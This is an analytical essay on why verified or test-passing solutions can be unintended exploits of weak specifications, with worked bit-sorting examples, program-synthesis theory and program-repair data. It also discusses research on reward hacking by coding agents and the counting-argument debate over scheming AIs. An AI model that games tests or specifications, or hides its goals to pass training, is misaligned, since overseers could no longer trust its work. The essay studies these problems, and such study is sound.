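# The ratio of unintended to intended solutions and what stronger search finds

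## Specifications, verifiers and solutions the author did not intend

A specification is a condition that a machine can apply to a proposed solution, such as a logical formula about a program, the statement of a theorem, or a suite of tests. A verifier, such as a proof checker, constraint solver, or test runner, applies the condition and accepts or rejects the solution. A search is any process that proposes candidates until the verifier accepts one. Computer scientists have long used this arrangement to generate programs automatically. It is now also used with language models, which write code and proofs faster than people can read them.

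The verifier checks a candidate only against the specification, so it cannot enforce requirements the author left out. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sorting. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier therefore correctly accepts the proof.

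The satisfying set of a specification is all the candidates in the search space that meet it. Members that do what the author wanted are intended solutions, and the rest are unintended solutions, or exploits. The word "exploit" doesn't imply intent here, so the empty-list program is one whether a model looked for a loophole or a blind enumeration happened to reach it. A correct verifier certifies only that a candidate is in the satisfying set. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives an even smaller example, a function named "inc" that returns x − 1. The function is correct under its only specification, which is that it takes an integer and returns an integer.

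*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions for program synthesis that carry over well to other settings. A problem consists of a specification φ(f, x), which relates a function f to an input x, and a grammar, which fixes the set of expressions the search may use. An expression e from the grammar solves the problem if φ(e, x) holds for every x. The paper studies a search loop in which a learner proposes an expression, and an oracle either proves that it meets the specification or returns a counterexample. The learner then proposes an expression that fits all the counterexamples so far. The loop stops at the first expression the oracle passes.

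### A pair of bits

There are 4⁴ = 256 functions that take a pair of bits and return a pair of bits, because each of the four possible inputs can go to any of four outputs. The author wants the one that sorts the pair and writes the specification "the output is in non-decreasing order". This excludes only the output 10. Each input still has three permitted outputs, so 3⁴ = 81 functions satisfy the specification, but only one of them sorts the pair.

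| Input | Outputs in non-decreasing order | Those that also rearrange the input |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, 01, 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 00, 01, 11 | 01 |
| 10 | 00, 01, 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 00, 01, 11 | 11 |

Of the other 80, eight give a wrong output on only one input, and sixteen are wrong on all four. Three return a fixed output whatever the input (one returns 00, one 01 and one 11), and these are the most similar to the program that returns an empty list.

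Suppose the learner starts with the function that returns its input unchanged. The oracle rejects it because it sends 10 to 10, and returns a counterexample, which Padhi and colleagues define as an input paired with some output that the specification allows for it. For the input 10, that output could be 01, which the author wants, but the specification also allows 00. If the oracle returns 00, the learner must from then on send 10 to 00, which rules out the sort. The constant function 00 fits, and the oracle accepts it. The oracle can rule out the intended solution in this way because it chooses the output using only the specification.

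A second clause could be "the output is a rearrangement of the input". Alone, this clause allows four functions (the sort, the reverse sort, the swap and the function that changes nothing). The two clauses together allow only the sort, whatever the length of the list. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction. Two sorted rearrangements of the same list must begin with the same smallest element, and the same argument then applies to the rest of the list.

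*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) works with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and defines A(x) as the set of outputs that a specification admits on input x. A specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every admissible input, and weak if it has more than one for some input. The first clause alone gives A(x) three members for every input, and the two clauses together give it one. When a specification constrains each input separately, as both clauses do, the number of satisfying functions is the product of the sizes of these sets, so it grows quickly with the number of inputs even if each input admits only a few outputs. For triples of bits instead of pairs, the first clause admits four ordered outputs for each of the eight inputs, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions satisfy it, of which one sorts.

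A specification that is weak in this technical sense is not necessarily faulty. An author who asks for any route between two towns, for example, would accept many answers. A specification is too weak only if it allows outputs that its author would reject, and whether it does depends on the author's preferences, which the formula does not contain.

Tests can also admit unintended solutions. A test suite that checks only the inputs 01 and 10, and requires the output 01 for both, leaves the outputs for 00 and 11 unconstrained. Sixteen functions from two bits to two bits pass it, and fifteen of them are unintended.

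These counts are of functions, but a search handles programs. Many programs compute the same function, and a search does not reach them all at equal rates, so the counts are little help in predicting outcomes until one decides how to weight the solutions. Two programs can even agree on every input when only one of them is a solution the author intended. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) had one language model turn the eligibility criteria of clinical trials into a logical predicate, and asked a second model to write a method from an independent reading of the same text. One of the methods passed verification by calling the first model's predicate. Its outputs were right by the specification, but it did not provide the independent reading that the exercise was meant to produce.

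### Three faults behind a wrong acceptance

A verifier may accept something its author did not want because the verifier itself is faulty. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note for the proof assistant Lean, reports such a case from July 2026. A bug in the kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, allowed a malicious program to make it accept a proof of False, or of any other theorem. A "theorem" accepted this way has no valid proof and lies outside the satisfying set. The remedy is to patch the checker or add an independent second one. However, Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, also showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in a second checker. According to Computer Things, bugs of this kind are far rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong.

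The more common problem is a specification that is too weak. Silva and colleagues discuss a method that should compute how many rungs must be added to a ladder before someone can climb it. Its postcondition, the condition on the result, requires only that the number be at least zero. A version that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, although the original method returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a climber who can reach one unit at a time.

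Carefully built systems can have the same gap. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to execute each request exactly once. The implementation did so anyway, but when outside researchers used a small patch to disable the removal of duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. The specification therefore allowed both intended and unintended solutions. IronFleet's developers delivered an intended one, presumably because they knew what they were trying to build. An automatic search that works from the specification alone lacks that information.

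The remaining possibility is a specification that is wrong. Amster and colleagues show a contract for a method that should remove the first element of an array. Because one index is off, the contract describes the array without its last element. It fixes the contents of the output completely, so it would count as strong in the sense above, but no program that meets it does what the author intended. Similarly, in the bits example, "non-increasing order" plus "a rearrangement of the input" leaves only the reverse sort, so no search can return the intended function. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) distinguishes specifications that are too weak, which accept buggy programs, from incorrect ones, which reject correct programs. "Non-increasing order" by itself does both, because it admits 81 functions and the intended sort is not among them.

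A perfect checker fixes the first fault but not weak or wrong specifications, which are the faults that affect what a search finds.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often specifications are unfaithful in practice. In the paper's pipeline, a language model writes a specification and an implementation, and every component that leaves the pipeline carries a proof tied to that specification. On two sets of programming tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Using these rates as a proxy for unfaithful specifications assumes that the hidden tests and the rest of the toolchain are correct. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced another group's pipeline, whose worked example for the model contained no postcondition. Dafny accepted 99.1% of that pipeline's programs on a standard set of coding tasks,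 but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, acceptance established properties such as termination but almost nothing about the output.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Unintended solutions matter most where people would rely on a proof instead of observation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. A plan that meets the specification by exploiting a gap in it passes verification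 just as a safe plan does. The paper warns that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation. It also calls for specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system can stop optimising once it meets them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, expects the problem to become more central. The programme has given up much of its early hope for an international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" and now puts most of its effort into tools for AI-assisted verification. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

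### Two answers about stronger search

Nobody disputes that loose specifications have exploits in their satisfying sets. The disagreement is about what happens as the search grows stronger.

One answer is that stronger search itself produces more exploitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models learn to earn reward by unwanted means, treats this behaviour as a structural consequence of Goodhart's law, under which an imperfect measure eventually diverges from the goal it stood for if it is optimised hard enough. Dalrymple and colleagues base their call for very accurate specifications on the same law.

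The rival answer is that the make-up of the satisfying set determines how likely an accepted solution is to be an exploit. If we draw functions uniformly at random from the 256 and keep those the verifier accepts, on average 1 in 81 of the accepted functions will sort, whether we make a thousand draws or ten million. The longer run will find more of the 80 exploits, but a given accepted function is no more likely to be one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general result of this form for language models. With a fixed task, generator and verifier, extra samples raise the chance that something gets accepted but do not change the probability that an accepted answer is correct.

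A defender of the first answer can reasonably reply that nobody searches by picking solutions at random. The published measurements do not settle the matter either, and at first sight they conflict. *SpecBench* (2026) measured exploitation by coding agents as the gap between their results on tests they could optimise against and on tests held back from them. More capable models had smaller gaps, though never zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks at a rate of 0.6% and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so at 13.9%. The survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons across models.

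Part of the trouble is that "stronger" can mean at least four changes to a search. For example, a search can try more candidates from the same space, as in the lottery above. It can also work in a wider space. Padhi and colleagues gave the same synthesis tools six successively richer grammars, from equalities up to arbitrary integer arithmetic. In the bits example, the space would widen if the function could return fewer than two bits, which would make the empty output available on every input. A search can also have a better generator. A model trained on thousands of sorting routines will probably propose the sort early, even though the satisfying set still holds 80 exploits.

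Finally, a search can optimise a score harder by keeping the highest-scoring candidate instead of any candidate that is accepted. If the score rewards short code, the constant function 00 is likely to beat the sort. Iyengar shows that picking the top-scoring candidate replaces the average precision of accepted answers with the precision at the very top of the scale, which can be higher or lower. *SpecBench* varied the generator, while the DeepSeek comparison mainly varied the optimisation, so a fall in the first and a rise in the second are compatible. These two changes are not fully separate, because reinforcement learning also changes the generator it trains.

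## The ratio and how solutions are weighted

Let I be the set of intended solutions in the satisfying set S, and U the set of unintended ones. A weighting w gives each solution a non-negative number, and w(I) and w(U) are the totals for the two sets. The ratio is r = w(U)/w(I). The share of exploits is w(U)/(w(U) + w(I)), which equals r/(1 + r). Exploits hold half of the weight at a ratio of 1 and 98.8% of it at a ratio of 80. The share changes little at high ratios, and a tenfold increase to 800 raises it only to 99.9%.

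The share of accepted programs that are exploits can be much higher than the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. Suppose a generator proposes an intended program once in 10,000 attempts and a wrong one the rest of the time, and the verifier's false-positive rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts about ten exploits and one intended program, so about 91% of the accepted programs are exploits.

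### The argument in four premises

The argument that the ratio decides what a search returns assumes that a verifier cannot tell intended from unintended members of S. In practice, verifiers run out of time. An automatic prover may pass a trivial program at once and time out on a correct sort because it cannot find the proof, so it is more likely to accept some members of S than others, and often these are unintended. The argument can account for this by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that the verifier accepts it. The same correction covers unreliable tests that pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. The verifier's input still doesn't include what the author intended, so any bias toward exploits is a side effect of something else, such as proof length. But the ratio among accepted solutions may be higher than the ratio in the set that the specification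 describes.

According to the next premise, anything that favours one kind of solution must therefore come from the generator or from a score that ranks candidates. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for N operation plans, has a classifier estimate the odds that each plan leads to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. The chosen plan depends on both the plans the model tends to write and the classifier's estimates. When N is very large, they expect the system to pick plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

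One can object that the verifier's feedback also favours some solutions over others. In the pair-of-bits example, a single counterexample from the oracle could rule out the sort permanently. The usual answer is to treat the feedback as part of the generator, whose weights then change from round to round. This is legitimate, but the weights can then no longer be determined from the learner alone, and a longer run no longer repeats the same draw.

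The next step in the argument is that if neither the generator nor the score favours a kind of solution, accepted solutions divide between the kinds in the same proportions as S. But a sampler that gives all programs equal weight doesn't give all behaviours equal weight, because some behaviours have far more programs than others. No sampler is neutral in every respect. Specifying the unit in which the sampler is neutral, such as programs or behaviours, makes the premise true, but the result then depends on the choice of unit.

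The last premise is that more search changes the division between intended and unintended solutions only if it changes the solutions' weights. This holds exactly for independent draws from a fixed generator. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent fact about neural networks, that drawing parameter settings at random until one fits the training data is the same as drawing once from the settings that fit. Failed draws don't affect later ones, so the number of draws it takes to find a solution has no effect on which solution is found.

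The argument is harder to apply to an enumerator, which tries candidates in a fixed order and never repeats one. If ten exploits come before the sort on its list, every accepted program is an exploit until the eleventh acceptance, when the share of exploits drops to ten in eleven. A longer search has changed the division even though the weights are the same. A weaker claim still holds for enumerators: the first solution is the same whatever the time limit, as long as the search gets that far. The argument therefore fits repeated sampling much better than it fits search in general.

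### What to count

Counting programs leaves the ratio undefined, because w(U) and w(I) are both infinite. Anyone can pad a program with comments, unused variables or steps that cancel out, so every behaviour that has one program has infinitely many. Taking a limit along a list of programs doesn't help, because the limit depends on the order of the list. If the list keeps alternating one intended program with two exploits, the ratio is 2, but reordering the same programs can give any other ratio.

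Neural networks have the same problem in a continuous form. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region of parameter space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. Some of these regions have infinite volume. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are never used, so the parameters attached to them can take any value without effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume with the probability distribution that sets a network's parameters before training, which makes every volume finite. They estimate that the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, or a network that behaves almost identically from this distribution is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

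Counting behaviours removes the padding. In the pair-of-bits example, there are then 80 exploits and one intended function. This count is well defined whenever the inputs and outputs are finite, but it describes a search only if the search is equally likely to pick each behaviour, which is true of few searches.

Another option is to keep counting programs but fix their length. Suppose a program is a string of L bits, and the bits after its working part can take any value. A working part of ℓ bits then comes in 2^(L−ℓ) versions. Say that in some language each of the three constant functions needs 10 bits, the sort needs 16, and each of the other 77 exploits needs 24. Each constant function then has 64 times as many versions as the sort, each of the other exploits has 1/256 as many, and the ratio is about 192. If adding a built-in sorting instruction to the language shortens the sort to 8 bits,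 the ratio falls to about 0.75, even though the specification and the 81 functions that satisfy it haven't changed.

Finally, one can weight each solution by q, the probability that the generator proposes it. The ratio is then q(U)/q(I), which is the form that predicts what a search returns. For example, the ratio is 1 to 90 for a language model that, when asked for a sort, proposes the sort 90% of the time, one of the 80 exploits 1% of the time, and something the verifier rejects the other 9%.

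| Weighting of the same satisfying set | Ratio | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Every program, any length | undefined | undefined |
| Every behaviour once | 80 | 98.8% |
| Programs of fixed length, no sorting instruction | 192 | 99.5% |
| Programs of fixed length, with a sorting instruction | 0.75 | 43% |
| The imagined language model | 1/90 | 1.1% |

When the counts are finite, a simple identity connects them to the generator's ratio:

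q(U)/q(I) = (number of exploits / number of intended solutions) × (average q of an exploit / average q of an intended solution).

For the imagined model, the count contributes a factor of 80 and the averages a factor of 1/7,200. The count is always part of the answer, but you can infer little about the answer from it without at least a rough idea of the averages.

### The dispute over counting arguments

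The best-known dispute over whether counts predict outcomes is about trained networks. Training data acts as a specification that a great many networks fit, and those networks behave differently on other inputs. Carlsmith (2023), *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemers" to mean models that perform well in training because doing so serves goals they have beyond it. A schemer can have almost any goal and still score well, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so more possible schemers than non-schemers score well. Other things equal, one might then expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this inference directly from counts the "strict" counting argument. He gives more weight to a looser version, which assigns substantial probability to schemers because training could produce them in many ways, unless there is some reason training would avoid them.

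Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. In their example, a network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions fit all 992 problems, and the proportion of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to represent. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. Networks trained on such problems still generalise, so stochastic gradient descent does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit the data.

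Many solutions can fit the training data but generalize badly, and ordinary training can still miss them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a validation set. The resulting "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5% on the test set, even though many poisoned networks were close to it in parameter space.

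Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The ratio of short chords to long ones is therefore 2, 1 or 3, although the set of chords is the same. The essay concludes that "random" means nothing until someone describes the sampling process.

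Several replies accept that counting functions is a mistake but deny that this rules out counting altogether. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the post, argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple specification leaves spare bits that can take any value. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy, treats a network as a one-megabyte file. If a lookup table of the training data fills half the file, the other half can hold anything, which gives 2 to the power of 4 million possible files. If a short program that captures the real pattern takes one kilobyte, there are about 2 to the power of 7,992,000. The networks that generalise are therefore the overwhelming majority, which fits what happens in practice. On this view, the parody refutes counting over functions but not counting over parameter settings.

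Another commenter asks why the count matters once simplicity supplies the weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket probably loses, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A reply in the thread says to multiply the number of cases by their relative probability, as in any calculation with finitely many outcomes. Both sides seem right, since that product is the identity above. With 80 exploits to one intended solution, an exploit remains the more likely result unless the intended solution is more than 80 times as likely as the average exploit. In the addition example, the corresponding factor has more than a hundred million digits and training still overcame it, so even a very lopsided count is weak evidence on its own.

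In an experiment cited in the same thread, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. An astronomical number of strange policies still fitted the new training data, but none had enough weight to matter. "Go right" had been a problem because training was likely to find it, regardless of how many other exploits existed.

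None of this shows that schemers are improbable. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but the failure of uniform weighting cannot support that figure by itself, since it leaves the ratio unknown. Their low estimate depends on separate claims about how solutions are weighted. One is that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Byrnes also points to a difference between schemers and networks that memorise their examples. A held-back test exposes a network that has memorised, but a capable schemer would pass because it gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is. The good record of networks on such tests is therefore little evidence of how much weight schemers have.

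*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, that counts give some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how the systems are actually trained. A commenter objects that nearly any weighting will give friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds a lot of specific information into it. The author replies with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces friendliness. This seems the fairest statement of where the argument stands.

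### Random sampling compared with gradient descent

If counting functions is misleading, counting parameter settings might work better. According to the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, networks that fit the training data and generalise well occupy far more of parameter space than networks that fit it but generalise poorly. Researchers can test this with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until a network fits the training data. If the resulting networks generalise as well as those trained by gradient descent, they do so mostly because of how parameter space is divided, and the training method adds little.

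Early results were encouraging. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found that two variants of gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as near-uniform sampling of parameters that fit the training data. They tested one small network and approximated the sampling mathematically. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) cite work suggesting that networks with random parameters already strongly favour simple functions. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that on a small task with spiral-shaped data, the largest regions of perfectly fitting networks had very high test accuracy.

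Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent. Their experiments used at most 32 training examples, because the time random guessing takes to find a fit grows quickly with the amount of data. Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more data and a method borrowed from physics, and reported that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as trained ones or better.

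Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They restricted every parameter to +1 or −1, which made the number of possible settings finite, at 2 to the power of 75,958 for their smallest network. They then estimated how many settings produced each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few parameters at a time, and it steers away from combinations it has already visited often. How strongly it must steer away from each combination to visit them all equally shows how common that combination is. The results for that network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were as follows.

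| Training examples | Test accuracy, typical random fit | Test accuracy, stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

In each row, both methods use the same training data and the same set of networks, and differ only in how they choose among the networks that fit the data. With 30 examples, gradient descent is roughly twice as accurate. By 600 examples, the gap has shrunk from 27 points to 7. But for a wider network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, gradient descent was still 11.7 points ahead with 600 examples. These networks are also small, and their parameters take only two values, unlike those of ordinary networks.

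Two searches over the same satisfying set gave very different results, so the set alone does not determine the outcome. But the choice of search mattered less as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues found that with more data, the fitting networks clustered more tightly around a single test accuracy, which leaves less room for the search method to make a difference. Weightings matter most when specifications are loose. At the other extreme, only one behaviour satisfies the complete sorting specification, so the ratio is zero under every weighting of behaviours.

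Alexander and colleagues prove that the shape of the search space also matters. They study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. Guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, but it improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. The two proofs rest on somewhat different assumptions about the network. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout, so a ratio calculated for blind sampling would have wrongly predicted that trained networks get worse as they get wider.

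### Is the ratio only a restatement?

If the weights are the generator's own, q(U)/q(I) is by definition the odds that an accepted solution is an exploit. Saying that this ratio drives exploitation is then close to circular. Pakman and colleagues make the same objection to the volume hypothesis, which they call "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. They prefer to start from a network's bias towards simple functions, which one can define without mentioning the test set.

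The "ill-defined" part of the charge arises because training data alone does not determine which solutions count as good. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise noisy new data. Networks drawn by random sampling kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. Before the noisy data was introduced, someone who wanted only correct arithmetic would have counted both kinds as intended. Requiring robustness as well would have changed which networks counted, and therefore the ratio. The remedy is to decide what counts as intended before measuring anything, for example by writing the held-back tests first.

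The charge of tautology is fair for the formula itself, because no experiment could refute an identity. But the claim that weights measured on one occasion will predict the outcome on another can be tested. For example, someone might claim that the share of exploits in the first thousand accepted solutions will also be the share in the next million. This follows mathematically if the draws are independent, but it could easily be false for an agent that keeps notes from one attempt to the next. If that agent's share of exploits rose steadily, it would support the view that stronger search itself causes exploitation.

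One can also predict how a change to the specification will affect the ratio. Suppose that exploits outnumber intended solutions nine to one among a generator's accepted samples, and that a new clause would reject 90% of those exploits and none of the intended solutions. The ratio should fall from 9 to 0.9, and exploits' share of accepted samples from 90% to 47%. One can calculate this from the old samples before running the new search. The prediction will fail if the generator reads the new clause and changes what it proposes, as a language model may. The size of the error then measures how far the generator's weighting of solutions has shifted.

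The riskiest prediction uses weights measured without running the generator. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) tested a prediction of this kind, using volume in parameter space as the weight. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST examples also fits any 1% of them, yet training on that 1% never produces a network that good. If volume is the reason, the networks that training produces from the small dataset should occupy more of parameter space than the better ones, and the order should reverse as the dataset grows. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the networks produced by training had the larger volumes at every dataset size. On modular arithmetic and a task with spiral-shaped data, they sometimes had the smaller volumes. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may together outweigh a few large ones. That could reconcile the prediction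 with these cases, but their method measures the region around one network at a time and cannot measure the total.

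## Wider search spaces and the number of exploits

When a search space is widened, every exploit already in it remains. Whether a program is an exploit depends on the specification and on what the author wanted, and neither changes when more programs become available. Intended solutions usually remain too. Both numbers can grow, so the ratio of exploits to intended solutions can rise or fall.

The pair-of-bits example shows both directions. The specification is again "the output is in non-decreasing order", and the author wants the sort.

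| Functions the search may use | Exploits | Intended solutions | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four constant functions | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Those four and the sort | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| All functions from two bits to two bits | 80 | 1 | 98.8% |
| The same, but outputs may be shorter | 1,295 | 1 | 99.9% |

In the last row, each input has seven possible outputs (the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits). Only 10 is out of order, which leaves six valid outputs for each of the four inputs, so 6⁴ = 1,296 functions satisfy the specification.

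More generally, suppose a space holds u exploits and i intended solutions, and widening it adds Δu exploits and Δi intended solutions. The new ratio, (u + Δu)/(i + Δi), lies between the old ratio, u/i, and the ratio in the added region, Δu/Δi. Widening therefore lowers the ratio only if the added region has a lower ratio than the original space, regardless of the region's size.

There is still some reason to expect the ratio of unintended to intended behaviours to rise eventually. If the author wants exactly one behaviour, then once the space includes it, any further behaviours that pass must be exploits. This argument doesn't apply to counts of programs, because a richer language also adds new ways to write the sort.

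### Overfitting in program synthesis

Padhi and colleagues prove a closely related result about the loop in which a learner proposes expressions and an oracle returns counterexamples. At any point in the loop, some expressions fit all the examples so far but violate the specification. The number of these is the "potential for overfitting":

Ω is the number of expressions in the grammar that return y on input x for every example (x, y) but do not satisfy the specification.

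They prove in Theorem 5 that Ω never falls as the grammar grows, if the specification and the examples stay the same. The one-line proof is that any expression that counts towards Ω in the smaller grammar also belongs to the larger one, where it fits the same examples and violates the same specification.

For instance, take the complete sorting specification, with both clauses, and the single example 10 → 01. A small grammar might contain only the four functions that rearrange their input. Two of them, the sort and the swap, fit the example, so Ω is 1. In the grammar of all 256 functions, 64 fit the example and Ω is 63. A second example, 01 → 01, rules out the swap and brings Ω to 0 in the small grammar, but leaves 15 wrong candidates in the large one.

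A learner may thus need more examples in a richer grammar, and Padhi and colleagues prove that no learner can always avoid this. They assume a deterministic learner, whose next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has seen, so it cannot propose more functions than there are sequences of counterexamples. There are 256 functions from pairs of bits to pairs of bits, but only 1 + 16 + 192 = 209 sequences of at most two counterexamples. So every such learner will fail to find some function with two counterexamples, although a different learner could guess that function at once.

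To test this in practice, they ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with each of their six grammars. The task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds when a loop starts, stays true on every pass, and is strong enough to prove a claim about the result. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem. Richer grammars let the tools solve some new problems, but every tool also failed on some problems it had solved with a simpler grammar. With multiplication by a constant added to the grammar, the solver CVC4 failed on 21 such problems.

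The tool LoopInvGen, for example, could not solve the problem fib_19 with equalities alone. With a grammar that added inequalities, it needed 19 rounds of proposal and counterexample and took 0.32 seconds. With the richest grammar, it needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds. With an intermediate grammar, it found exactly the same invariant in 57 rounds. In the additional rounds with the richest grammar, it proposed invariants with clauses such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which fitted the examples so far but were unlikely to hold more widely.

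fib_19 is not typical, though. Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars, and the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. In 67% of those slowdowns the number of rounds did not change, which suggests that the tool simply had more expressions to go through. The number of rounds rose in 27% and fell in 6%. Overfitting was therefore real but accounted for a minority of the slowdowns.

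The losses were also avoidable. Padhi and colleagues ran copies of a tool in parallel, one on each grammar up to the richest one allowed. Failures tended to fall as the grammars grew, so the wider space did no harm as long as other copies were still searching the narrower ones.

### From rejected candidates to exploits

Ω counts candidates that fit the examples but violate the specification. The oracle will reject these candidates, so they are not exploits. An exploit is analogous, with the specification in place of the examples and the author's intention in place of the specification. It fits the specification, so the oracle accepts it, but it violates the intention.

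The proof of Theorem 5 still holds after this substitution, because it assumes only that the larger space contains the smaller one and that neither condition depends on which space the search uses. The second assumption can fail if the author wants the best solution available. For example, someone who asks for any route between two towns but hopes for the shortest may no longer be satisfied with the old route once a shorter road opens. Widening the space then turns an intended solution into an unintended one.

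The experimental results transfer less well, because a wrong proposal in the synthesis loop only delays the search, whereas an exploit ends it. The rise from 19 rounds to 88 is evidence that a richer grammar can expose a learner to more wrong candidates, but it does not measure how often a search would end in an exploit.

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with their outputs, and a tool looks for a program that fits them. Padhi and colleagues exclude these tools from their theory because the examples are the whole specification, so any program that fits is valid. But the user normally has a rule in mind, and a program that fits the examples but breaks the rule is an exploit in the sense used here. Without an oracle to check programs beyond the examples, the tool would return it. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh in which such a tool needed significantly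 fewer examples to find programs that generalised when it searched a series of increasingly rich grammars.

### Patches that pass the tests

Automatic program repair provides direct counts of exploits. A repair system receives a faulty program and a test suite that exposes the fault, and searches for a patch that makes every test pass. Such a patch is called "plausible", but it may still be wrong on inputs that the tests don't cover, in which case it exploits the test suite.

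In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects from eight open-source programs. Both rank a program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the fault, then try a fixed set of edits on the top-ranked ones, such as putting a condition in front of a statement or replacing one variable with another.

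Long and Rinard varied the width of this space in three ways. The systems could edit the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. They could use only simple conditions, which test whether a value equals a constant, or richer ones with "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two values. They could replace a value only with another value, or also with a small expression such as a sum. Together these options give 16 configurations. The standard one uses the top 200 statements, simple conditions and no replacement expressions.

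Correct patches were rare in every configuration. For 45 of the 69 defects, no search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one, and the largest number for any defect was four. Correctness was unusually easy to judge because the correct patches were all small and matched the developers' own fixes.

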